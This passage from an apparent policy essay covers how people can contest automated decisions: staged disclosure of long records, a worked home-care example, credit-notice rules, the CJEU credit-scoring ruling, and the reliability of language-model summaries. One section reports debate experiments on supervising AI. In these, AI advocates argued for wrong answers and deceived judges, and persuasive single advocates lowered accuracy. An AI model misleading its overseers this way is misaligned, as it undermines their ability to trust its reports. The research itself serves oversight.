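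Freiesleben et al., and Huang and Grote, similarly propose letting the affected person choose a limited number of queries. It is mildly encouraging that three papers with different methods arrived at nearly the same idea, but none reports a trial with real applicants.

The evidence from such a test can vary widely in strength. When Tomas enters his real income, he learns what the bank's own model would have decided about him. The engineer learns what the model is sensitive to by entering a graduation year that isn't hers. Her result is a counterfactual and has the limits described above, unless it shows that the model uses a feature the employer isn't allowed to use, such as age.

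People will also disagree about which changes should be irrelevant. In another of the engineer's tests, replacing older software tools on her CV with newer ones raises the score to 0.69, but an employer might reasonably care which tools she knows. Stewart accepts that such disputes are inevitable and leaves them to whoever decides the appeal.

Stewart proposes a limit of 50 queries as a starting point for regulators. The limit is meant to stop people from working out where the model's decisions change and using this to game it. Huang and Grote would limit queries for privacy, because unrestricted queries could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Stewart estimates that standard tests for race, gender, age and disability would use 10 to 15 queries, leaving the rest for the person to test their own suspicions. An organisation could cheat by running a fairer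 model in test mode, much as carmakers have cheated in emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

Someone with 50 queries may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare this person to a patient with a headache who knows her habits better than any doctor does, but not which of them matter. They suggest that caseworkers could help. Fraud checks such as HMRC's pose a harder problem, because open testing could teach people how to avoid detection. Stewart would allow people to test these checks only through intermediaries such as licensed representatives.

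### What 21 citizens asked for

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 members of the public about what they would need to contest a decision. All had rented out their homes for short stays, and they differed in how much they knew about AI. Participants imagined that they had been flagged by a system that the city of Amsterdam had designed but never put into use. After a report about an address, the system would estimate the probability that someone was illegally renting it to tourists. Participants described what they would contest, how they would do it and what information they would want.

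They asked for information that would help them understand the decision and put things right. They also wanted to discuss that information with officials and with outsiders such as legal advisers. They wanted support in making the challenge, from the authority and from other people in the same position, and they wanted to know who was responsible for what.

Twenty-one interviews can show that these needs exist but not how common they are, and nobody in the study stood to lose money. People with a home to rent out are also probably better off than most benefit claimants. If they want help understanding a decision, people who are ill or short of money probably need at least as much.

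### What a notice cannot leave out

A condensed notice can omit most of the decision record and still support a challenge. The data about the person is the hardest part to shorten, because a bank that lists only its main reasons may leave out the figure that is wrong. An income of €2,400 a month is not unusual, so Tomas's letter might list his short credit history as the reason and omit his earnings. The German credit dataset has 20 features per person, which would fit on one page. A lender that uses hundreds could at least list every value where a plausible error would change the decision.

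The order and layout of these items are a separate problem. The list itself is an inference from the errors and failures above, and none of the works discussed here tested it on real notices. A notice should include:

- what the organisation has decided, when the decision takes effect, and what part software played in it
- the facts about the person on which the decision depends, with the value on file and the source of each
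- the rule or threshold that the organisation applied and the person's own score, if there is one (in a fraud check, at least the recorded event that raised the question)
- how to correct a fact, and how to send evidence that the software did not consider
- the deadline for replying, and what will happen if no reply arrives
- how to see the rest of the record and, if a model was involved, how to have it run again with corrected or changed inputs
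- who is responsible for the decision, and how to reach a person who can answer questions about it

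## How should a long record be disclosed in stages?

A notice with every item on that list would take up a page or two, but the decision record behind it may run to hundreds. Research on consumer contracts, medical consent and police warnings suggests that most people would read little of the record and understand less if the organisation sent it all at once, even though doing so looks like the most open choice.

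### How much people take in

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) gathered much of this research to argue against mandated disclosure, which requires companies and professionals to give people information to help them make better decisions. In one of their examples, a software company's licence agreement promised $1,000 to a user who responded, and nobody did until four months and 3,000 downloads later. They also cite a study in which about one person in 1,000 scrolled through a website's terms before agreeing to them. Those few spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged over 2,000 words.

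Medicine is a fairer comparison with a benefit or a loan than a software licence is, because few people expect much to depend on a licence. Patients who answer simple questions straight after a long explanation commonly get only a third to a half of them right. In one large study of breast cancer patients, fewer than half understood the survival rates, although they thought these were important. Another group of researchers mailed people an explanation of how health plans pay doctors, then telephoned to quiz them and repeat the main points. Most still could not answer more than half of the questions.

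Shortening the text does not solve the problem by itself. The Miranda warning, which US police read to suspects to tell them about their rights to silence and a lawyer, averages about 96 words. When researchers asked detainees to paraphrase each part immediately after hearing it, 38.5% showed good comprehension of the easiest wording and 20.5% of moderately difficult wording. Only 6.8% accurately recalled that a court-appointed lawyer is free. A one-page notice could fail in the same way if, for example, readers didn't realise that objecting is free.

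Ben-Shahar and Schneider also describe an "accumulation problem", in which people receive far more disclosures than they can absorb. They imagine a man who reads every warning, contract and privacy policy he meets in a day and has little time for anything else. They argue that more information might help someone with only one decision to make, but that nobody is in that position. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they add that regulators lack the tools to design disclosures that would solve this problem.

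Their argument applies best to terms that people encounter in large numbers, before anything has gone wrong. A person who has just lost a benefit wants to change a particular decision, so she will probably read at least the first page. But the cancer patients also had strong reasons to pay attention, so motivation may get people to read a notice without helping them understand it.

*Why knowing what to do is not enough* (2019), by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), is about people who know what they ought to do and still don't do it. Taking action, staying calm and persevering are separate capacities from intelligence, and hard times weaken them, even in well-educated people. The Dutch government responded by promising to check new policies against people's "capacity to act". Staged disclosure relies on this capacity too, because asking for more information is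 itself an action. If someone has to find a form, phone an office and wait for a reply before she can see her own data, the organisation has added to her work, even though she has less to read.

People also differ in how much they want to read. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 participants a story about a bank refusing a loan to a person called Kim. All of them saw what information the bank had requested. About half also saw how much each item had counted in the decision and which changes would have got Kim the loan.

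Of the 133 participants without this explanation, 115 wrote that the bank should give detailed reasons. Of the 134 who had it, 70 approved of the level of detail and 51 wanted to know more about the process or the software. But 23 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to understand, or understandable only to people who knew about AI.

In a preliminary study by Yurrita and colleagues, 25 of 58 people preferred the fullest of five kinds of explanation, which combined the weight of each factor with the changes that would have reversed the decision. It also got the most votes for being understandable. These results don't support the view that less text is always clearer. However, the researchers measured opinions and didn't test what participants had understood. Participants were also considering a refusal given to someone else, and 60% of those in the main study had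 at least a bachelor's degree.

### Three layers

Staged disclosure lets people with different needs use the same record. It has three layers:

- The decision page gives the decision, its effect, the deadline, the decisive reasons and data, and how to object.
- The data sheet gives all the data about the person that the software used, where each item came from, and what would have changed the result.
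- The indexed record contains everything else, in a form that people can search.

The decision page must contain everything a person needs to object. The data sheet should come in the same envelope or be one tap away. The organisation can provide the indexed record on request, but it should not require a reason, and it should pause the deadline while it prepares the file. HMRC stages the questions in its shortened Child Benefit form in a similar way.

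The evidence against sending everything at once is stronger than the evidence for this three-layer arrangement. The loan study compared an explanation with no explanation, and HMRC changed too many other things at the same time to show what its shorter form achieved. A better trial would use notices that each contain a known error. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive the decision page alone, all three layers, or the unsorted file, and count how many found the error and objected in time.

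### Ruth's 400 pages

Ruth, an invented woman of 71 with Parkinson's disease, receives 24 hours of home care a week from her local council. Every year a nurse visits and answers 30 questions about what Ruth can do. Software converts the answers into points. Anyone with 45 points or more gets 24 hours, and people with 30 to 44 points get 15. Ruth's score fell from 47 last year to 41 this year, and an official has approved the cut to 15 hours.

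Her file is 400 pages long and, at two minutes a page, would take her more than 13 hours to read. The table shows what the council would take from each part of the file for the decision page.

| Pages | Contents | What goes on the decision page |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Decision, calculation and approval | New hours, start date, score, cut-off and deadlines |
| 7–28 | The nurse's assessment | Three answers that could each decide the case |
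| 29–176 | Medical records | Nothing |
| 177–237 | Log of care visits | Nothing |
| 238–275 | Scoring manual | The rule for scoring those three answers |
| 276–349 | Technical documents about the software | Nothing |
| 350–400 | Letters and last year's assessment | Last year's version of the three answers |

The result could look like this:

> **From 1 June you will get 15 hours of home care a week instead of 24.**
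>
> You need 45 points to keep 24 hours, and you have 41. Software added up the points, and Daniel Hale, a care manager, approved the result.
>
> Correcting any one of these answers could give you back your 24 hours:
>
> - Getting out of bed: "manages alone" (last year: "needs one person")
> - Help at night: "none" (last year: the same)
> - Using the toilet: "manages alone" (last year: the same)
>
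> The nurse wrote down these answers on 14 April at 3 pm. She should have described how you manage at the time of day when you usually need most help.
>
> **If you object by 21 May, you will keep 24 hours while we check. The last day to object is 10 June.** Objecting is free, and you do not have to send proof now. You can object by marking the wrong answer and returning this page, or by calling Daniel Hale on the number below.
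>
> The next two pages show all 30 answers, because several small mistakes together could also change the result.

Ruth can get out of bed alone in the afternoon, when her medicine is working, but a care worker has to help her every morning. She marks the first answer and sends the page back. The correction adds five points, which brings her to 46.

In the unsorted file, the earlier deadline is on page 5, the nurse's answer is on page 14, the rule about the worst time of day is on page 251, and last year's answer is on page 362. Ruth would have to find all four and see how they fit together, within ten days if she wanted to keep her care in the meantime.

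The data sheet also lists the other 27 answers. It shows, for instance, that Ruth lost one point because the nurse thought she had become better at preparing meals. Correcting this alone would bring her to 42, which is not enough. But Ruth's daughter might notice two other mistakes as well and find that correcting all three makes up the difference.

The index to the full record should follow the questions in the assessment, not the order in which documents arrived. Under "getting out of bed", it would list the nurse's answer, last year's answer, the scoring rule, and the log, which shows that a care worker helped Ruth out of bed on 58 of the last 60 mornings. This activity is listed on the nurse's form as "transfers", so someone who searched the file for "bed" might miss the form on page 14. The index needs both the everyday and the official term. The council also has to make scanned pages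 readable by search tools and screen readers.

### What belongs on the decision page

The council sorted Ruth's file by one rule: anything that could change the outcome or end a right belongs on the decision page.

The council can apply the first half of the rule with its own software. Ruth is 4 points short. For each of the 30 questions, the software replaces the recorded answer with the next one up on the form and recalculates the total. If it reaches 45, the answer goes on the decision page. Only three answers qualify. No employee has to suspect a mistake or decide what Ruth would find interesting.

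This is easier to apply than a duty to disclose whatever matters. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a doctor who must tell patients what a reasonable person would consider significant about aspirin. The side effects they list range from nausea to a ruptured stomach, and the doctor cannot tell whether to mention the most likely or the most serious. The council can recalculate a decision it has already made, while the doctor has to guess how a choice will turn out.

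The second half of the rule covers facts that don't affect the score. If Ruth objects on 25 May, she can still win, but she will lose nine hours of care a week from 1 June until the council corrects its mistake. The decision page therefore has to include the 21 May deadline, even though an official might consider it a procedural detail.

The number of decisive facts depends on how close the case is. If Ruth had 44 points, almost any correction would restore her hours, so most of the 30 answers would be decisive. The decision page should then say that she is one point short and refer her to the whole list. The official would also have good reason to check the answers before sending the notice. If she had 32 points, no single correction would restore them, and the page should say so and give the answers that count most. Listing combinations of answers is impractical because 30 answers form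 435 pairs, so the sentence about small mistakes has to cover them.

This task is harder for lenders because a clerk can mistype an income by any amount. A lender can rerun its model with a different income but has to decide which incomes to try. Testing only small changes would miss a mistake such as the €1,000 missing from the file of Tomas, the loan applicant from the previous section.

The rule also misses evidence that nobody at the organisation has recognised as important. Suppose page 131 is a letter from Ruth's neurologist explaining that her medicine no longer works overnight. The software never used the letter, so recalculating the score will not reveal it. An adviser who searched the indexed record might find it. This is the best reason to keep the full file available, even if very few people open it.

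The way the page presents numbers also matters. In research that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, patients thought a "common" side effect affects about 45% of people, when the official EU meaning was 1% to 10%. In another study, 40% of participants, most of whom had some college education, could not solve a basic probability problem or convert a percentage to a proportion. "You need 45 points and have 41" is probably easier to understand than a repayment probability of 0.73. A lender that uses probabilities could explain what the number means for the decision, for instance that the applicant fell short but would have qualified with a higher income.

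### Four reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, a US credit rule, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application rather than the facts behind the refusal. The Federal Reserve's official commentary on the rule does not set a number of reasons but advises that disclosing more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant".

This warning against long lists is sensible, although the commentary offers no evidence for the number four. Four isn't a strict limit either. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if there are more than four. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

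A lender can choose its reasons by a method the commentary accepts and still leave out a wrong figure, as Tomas's letter might. In one such method, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, then reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest below that average.

Suppose Tomas applied to a US lender that used this method. He scores below average by 12 points on credit history, 10 on debt, 9 on time at his address, 8 on recent applications and 7 on income. A lender that stopped at four reasons would leave out his income, even if correcting it would add enough points for him to pass. The sorting rule would put his income on the decision page, because the rule is based on what a correction would do, not on how far he is below average.

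Even if the notice listed income, Tomas might not learn that the lender had the wrong figure. The commentary allows lenders to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so "income" would be a sufficient description. Under a different law, US applicants may also receive a list of up to four or five factors that lowered their credit score, but this list doesn't replace the lender's own reasons.

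The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July, but the amended commentary still contains the advice about four reasons. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three principal changes, none of which concerns the number of reasons. The CFPB removed the provisions on practices that are neutral on paper but disadvantage a protected group, narrowed a ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted some special lending programmes.

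The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks a court, on behalf of four plaintiffs, to review the amendments. If they win, the advice should survive, since it is older than the amendments. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists other guidance that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, including two circulars about refusal notices, one of them on decisions by complex algorithms. Lenders therefore have less official help in applying the rule to complex models, but they must still give specific and accurate reasons.

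### A €10 phone contract

The EU's highest court has considered how much an organisation must explain when someone asks. In the case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that rates people's creditworthiness. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, her credit score was in fact good.

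An Austrian court ruled that the firm had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court enforcing this ruling was unsure what the firm had to hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

According to the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm alone is not a concise and intelligible explanation. According to the legal commentary, a detailed description of every step would not be one either. By this standard, Ruth's council could not satisfy a request for an explanation by sending her the 74 pages of technical documents.

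The court also suggested telling people to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is part of what the data sheet does. The legal commentary presents this as a requirement, but the press release describes it only as something that "could in particular be appropriate", so an organisation might be able to meet the standard in another way.

The judgment interprets the GDPR's right of access, which lets people ask an organisation for information about its use of their data. It therefore supports the data sheet more directly than the decision page. An organisation could answer every request very well and still send a first notice that gave nobody a reason to ask. But according to the CJEU, the explanation is meant to help people challenge the decision, and an answer that arrived after the deadline for objecting would do little to help them.

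Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU did not give the customer an automatic right to see protected information. But an organisation that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

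In a staged record, the index could list each withheld document, describe it briefly, and name the authority or court that will decide whether to disclose it. The person would then at least know that something was missing, but she might still have to wait a long time for a decision. The Austrian customer went through several stages of proceedings over a €10 contract, and few people could do that in the weeks they have to answer a notice.

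### Readers who stop, and organisations that choose

Most people will probably stop at the decision page. If one shopper in 1,000 scrolls through a website's terms, few benefit claimants will search a 400-page file. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could reasonably object that the lower layers mainly let the organisation claim it disclosed everything.

The design has to assume that they are right about most readers, so Ruth can object by marking one answer, without proof and without seeing the data sheet. An official should then search the indexed record for anything relevant, including the neurologist's letter, instead of checking only that answer. Otherwise people who stop reading early would not benefit from evidence the organisation already holds. Neither measure helps someone who reads the decision page, sees nothing wrong and never objects. If her case depends on three small mistakes in the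 data sheet, she will probably lose the hours.

The other objection is that the organisation writes the page most people will read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider report that disclosers who can choose their own words usually "beautify" them. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment badly. The plans were more likely to describe the payments as a reward for better care. Ruth's council could similarly write that her independence has improved, which sounds like good news and gives her nothing to correct.

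Lawmakers can respond by specifying in detail what the page must contain, but such lists tend to grow. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mention rules that require as many as 17 items for rent-to-own shops and more than 30 for used cars. Each item may be well justified, but together they recreate the long document that the page was supposed to replace.

The sorting rule offers some protection because other people can repeat it. Anyone with Ruth's 30 answers and the points for each can work out which three belong on the decision page, and an auditor could do this for a random sample of cases. The data sheet has to go out automatically so that Ruth or her daughter can notice an omission. A law could also prevent the deadline from starting until the organisation has sent a decision page with every fact the rule requires. The organisation would then lose time by hiding a decisive fact.

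These safeguards work less well when a lender keeps its model secret, because outsiders cannot repeat the calculation and the lender decides which corrections count as plausible. An auditor would need access to the model, or at least to a test copy. The organisation's control over the decision page is therefore a more serious problem than people reading only that page. They still get what they need most if the page is honest, but a slanted page may give them no reason to look further.

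## When can a summary stand in for the full record?

Suppose Ruth, the woman with Parkinson's disease from the previous section, objects to the cut in her home care. A panel member has half an hour for her case, and the council's software condenses her 400-page file into two pages. The decision page only had to help Ruth object, but this summary may be all the panel member reads before deciding. The panel member can safely rely on it if the full file would have led to the same decision, but can't know that from the summary alone.

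### Three faults

A summary can contain a false statement, for instance that a care worker helped Ruth out of bed on 5 of the last 60 mornings, when the log shows 58. It can omit something that matters, such as the log itself. It can also be slanted even when every sentence is true and nothing important is missing, because the wording or order makes some facts look less important than they are. A slanted summary might open with a paragraph on how much better Ruth has become at preparing meals and mention the 58 mornings in half a sentence at the end.

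A reader without the record can detect a false statement only if it conflicts with something else they know. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe AI tools that recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. Anyone who knows that the doctor and patient spoke by telephone can see the mistake. Other false statements are more plausible. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean court work, one model accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court's reasoning. The Supreme Court had rejected that reasoning and sent the case back, but a reader would have had to open the judgment to find out.

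Omissions are harder to notice because there is no sentence to question. Ruth may realise the summary leaves out the log, since she sees care workers fill it in every day, but the panel member may not know the log exists.

Slant is often a matter of judgement, and two people who have read the whole file may disagree about what deserved more space in the summary. Some slant is easier to identify. Fox and colleagues describe a case in which a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" but the written note gave a definite diagnosis. They call such cases "hardened uncertainty".

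Access to the record helps the panel member find false statements in the summary more than it helps them find omissions. They can check a statement by opening the page it came from, but to be sure that nothing is missing, they would have to read all 400 pages, which the summary was supposed to spare them.

### Rule 1006

US federal courts have had a rule for this problem since 1975. The current text, *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, lets a court admit a summary, chart or calculation as evidence of what a mass of documents, recordings or photographs contains. It sets these conditions:

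- The material must be too voluminous to examine conveniently in court.
- The material must itself be admissible, so nobody can use a summary to bring in evidence that the court would otherwise exclude.
- The party offering the summary must let the other parties examine or copy the originals, or duplicates of them, at a reasonable time and place.
- The court can order that party to produce the originals in court.

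The earlier wording of *Fed. R. Evid. 1006* allowed a party to "use" such a summary but did not specify whether the summary itself counted as evidence. Under an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2024, a court may now admit the summary as evidence whether or not anyone has introduced the underlying documents. According to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024), a trial lawyers' guide, the amendment resolved a disagreement among the federal appeals courts.

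The amendment also separates these summaries from illustrative aids, which only help a judge or jury understand the evidence. A speaker on the legal podcast Order in the Court explains in *Changes to Federal Rules of Evidence* that courts had often confused a summary that replaces the evidence with one that recaps evidence already heard. Under the new Rule 107, which Mondaq's *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* reproduces, illustrative aids are not evidence, and jurors normally can't have them during deliberations.

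The same distinction is useful outside court. If the panel member uses the summary to find the relevant pages in Ruth's file and then reads them, they can catch errors in the summary. If they read only the summary, it has become the evidence, whatever the council calls it, and Ruth should have the access that Rule 1006 gives an opposing party.

Access may not be enough for Ruth, though. Rule 1006 lets opponents check a summary but doesn't require anyone to check it. In a lawsuit, the opponent often has a lawyer who will look for mistakes. Ruth has a strong reason to look, but it would take her more than 13 hours. Rule 106, printed in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), has a similar weakness. When one side introduces part of a document, the other side can demand any other part that the court should, in fairness, consider at the same time. This helps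 only someone who knows what the first side left out.

### How accurate are summaries by language models?

In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) gave 12 language models the files of 100 US civil rights cases and compared their output with summaries by legal experts. One file was about as long as five novels. An automated grader looked for 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, captured about 55% of the details in the experts' summaries, and about 67% of the details it gave matched theirs. Some of the other third may have been true, because a model also lost points for true details that the expert had left out.

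The models did well on filing dates and badly on settlements, which are rarer and more complicated but matter more to most readers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was about 10% lower on the longest files than on the shortest. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Medical studies also tend to find more omissions than false statements, but their counting methods differ. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite that study's rates for GPT-4 and the results of a second study, in which clinicians reviewed summaries of patients' charts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a third study, of 12,999 sentences from clinical notes.

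| What reviewers checked | Omissions | False or unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 emergency visits | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| 147 patient charts | 46 in total | 5 in total |
| 12,999 sentences in clinical notes | 3.45% | 1.47% |

An error rate can be much lower per sentence than per note. If errors occur independently, a rate of 1.47% per sentence gives a 50-sentence note a 52% chance of containing at least one error.

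The number of omissions found also depends on how hard people look. Lin and colleagues trained software on past hospital records to predict which sentences a doctor would include in a summary. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, and showed two clinicians the ten sentences missing from each summary that the software ranked highest. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one clinician. The reviewers of the 147 charts found about one omission for every three summaries. The summaries were of different kinds, and requiring only one of two clinicians to agree is a lenient standard. But some of the difference is probably because people overlook omissions until someone points them out.

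Summaries by people have faults too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test at a Dutch hospital, where eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which a physician had written. They found the AI versions about as correct but less complete, and trusted 85% of them, compared with 96% of the physicians'. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians preferred the AI version in 25 of 70 cases. One AI summary in that study correctly reported a higher dose of a diabetes drug but attributed it to the patient's worsening condition, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well.

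None of these studies measured slant as a separate fault. Doing so would be difficult because reviewers would first have to agree on how much weight each fact deserved.

The test most like an official review comes from the UK. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials who decide asylum claims used AI summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. They reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, and the decisions the Home Office sampled were of similar quality in both groups.

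However, specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The result therefore applies only to summaries that passed this check, and the time specialists spent checking would have to be subtracted from the 23 minutes saved. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a campaign group, warns that omissions may affect outcomes in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it uses the tools in their cases. This removes an easy check, because the applicant is the person most likely to notice that part of her story is missing.

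### Judges who could not read the story

A panel member who sees only the council's summary is in much the same position as the judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024. The researchers wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. They gave the judges a question about a science fiction story and two answers, one right and one wrong, but did not let them read the story.

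For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly from a university debating team. In each debate, two of them read a story and argued before a judge for different answers to a question about it. They could quote short passages, which the system highlighted so the judge knew the wording was genuine. In the control condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single advocate, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4 as the advocate.

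In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI advocates throughout, with both human and AI judges. They added a condition in which judges saw only the question and the answers.

| Judges and advocates | Two opposing advocates | One advocate | No advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human advocates (2023) | 84% correct | 74% | Not tested |
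| Human judges, AI advocates (2023) | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Human judges, AI advocates (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI judges, AI advocates (2024) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges saw on average only 3.5% of the story, yet came within 8.5 points of the researchers' estimate of the best possible score. This is encouraging for anyone who has to decide from a summary, but the results were less encouraging when judges heard from a single advocate, called a consultant. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the mistaken judgments after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. When Khan and colleagues made AI advocates more persuasive, judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancies, so a persuasive summary from one side may be more dangerous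 than a clumsy one.

The debates had advantages that Ruth's case lacks. The advocates were about equally skilled and had both read everything. The stories were short, and exactly one of the two answers was right. Khan and colleagues stress that their result depends on checked quotes, because without them the advocate for the wrong answer could invent another story.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about science and technology. About half began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two AI advocates raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while reading a single advocate made no significant difference. The advocates had no hidden text to quote from, so the experiment tested the effect of argument more than that of evidence. Debate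 also helped one AI judge, GPT-5.2, but most of the other AI judges gained little, and some became less accurate.

The earlier control condition may also have made debate look too good, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is much less reliable than most summaries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing debate with a consultant who doesn't have to defend false answers.

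Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) ran a test closer to ordinary use. They told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. Some participants read arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage, so it probably made them somewhat less accurate when the model was right. In a second study, participants looked up the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People who expect a summary to be right may similarly read the source as confirming it.

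### Four safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is to link each claim to the passage it comes from. In Ruth's case, the panel member could follow the link to the log and see 58 mornings, not 5. Links help readers catch invented facts and wrong figures, but readers still have to check that the passage supports the whole claim. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives the example of a summary that valued a life insurance policy at $10 million and linked to testimony that contained the amount but did not mention life insurance. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the same defect in legal research, where a real source may not support the point it is cited for.

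Checking a summary's links can't reveal an omission or a slant. A summary that includes the nurse's answer that Ruth "manages alone" and links correctly to page 14 would pass this check even if it left out the log.

The council should therefore also state what the summary leaves out. If every claim in the summary links to its source page, software can list the pages that no claim links to. The panel member would see that the summary doesn't cite the log of care visits (pages 177 to 237) or the neurologist's letter (page 131). The list would reveal whole documents that were left out, but not facts omitted from pages that the summary cites for something else. A list of 300 unused pages also wouldn't show which ones matter.

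A list of important omissions would be more useful, but software isn't yet good at making one. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI judges could tell a complete medical note from a copy with one fault. On a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, the judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was an added or altered fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing one.

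The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the two best methods flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. Automated checkers can also raise too many alarms. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), one checker reported 262 errors in 52 mental health summaries, and human reviewers agreed with 39 of them.

A summary by the other side is the best of the four safeguards against slant. Ruth's representative could write a page that begins with the 58 mornings, showing the panel member how differently the same file can read. Such a summary also catches omissions that hurt Ruth, because her side has a reason to look for them. But it misses anything neither side finds. In 46% of the mistaken judgments after Michael and colleagues' debates, the advocate for the right answer had failed to use important evidence. Those advocates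 only had to search a short story, whereas Ruth's representative would have to search 400 pages.

If Ruth has nobody to write this page, the council could use software to write the strongest case for keeping her 24 hours, with checked quotes. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that this would help mainly when the council is wrong. A program that left the neurologist's letter out of one summary may well leave it out of the other. Farzi and colleagues have built a prototype that compares two summaries and marks facts from the transcript that are missing from both, but they have not tested it with users.

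Finally, the council can pick summaries at random and have someone compare them with the full files. This can reveal a fault that no single case would, such as the software always skipping handwritten pages. If 9% of summaries have a serious fault, as in the asylum trial, an auditor who checks 50 and notices every fault has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% have one, the chance is about 40%. An auditor who notices only half of the faults would have a 90% chance at the 9% rate.

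A thorough random check of 50 files as long as Ruth's would take more than 650 hours of reading. An auditor who only followed the links would save most of that time and find false statements, but would miss omissions. A sample also does little for any one person. If the council checks 2% of its summaries, there is a 98% chance that nobody will check Ruth's, so even an excellent audit result would not justify refusing her the file.

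## What does silence show?

Suppose Ruth's council sends her the decision page and has heard nothing by 10 June. A clerk marks the case "accepted", and her care stays at 15 hours a week. But the council knows only that it has no reply on file, not whether Ruth accepted the decision.

### Reasons for not replying

Any of these could explain Ruth's silence:

- She agrees with the decision.
- The notice never reached her, perhaps because she was in hospital.
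- She read the page but did not understand that she could object.
- She understood it but was too ill to act, or was waiting for her daughter to help.
- She is afraid that the council will reassess her and take away more hours.
- She thinks objecting isn't worth the effort, perhaps because she expects to lose.

Only agreement gives the council a reason to think the decision was right, and that reason is weak. Ruth might agree that she can get out of bed alone but not realise that, under the rules, the question is about her worst time of day.

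The other causes of silence are probably most common among the people whom a mistake would harm most. An illness, a house move or a lost job can lead an office to review someone's benefits and also stop that person from answering. An organisation can also cause silence by losing a reply or offering no way to send one.

### A button marked "accept now"

The UK Post Office recorded people as agreeing when they did not. Sub-postmasters run most of its branches, often inside their own shops, and from about 2000 they had to keep their accounts on a computer system called Horizon. When Horizon showed that a branch had less money than it should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. In *Bates v Post Office*, a High Court case brought by about 550 claimants, Fraser (2019) examined what the branch accounts proved.

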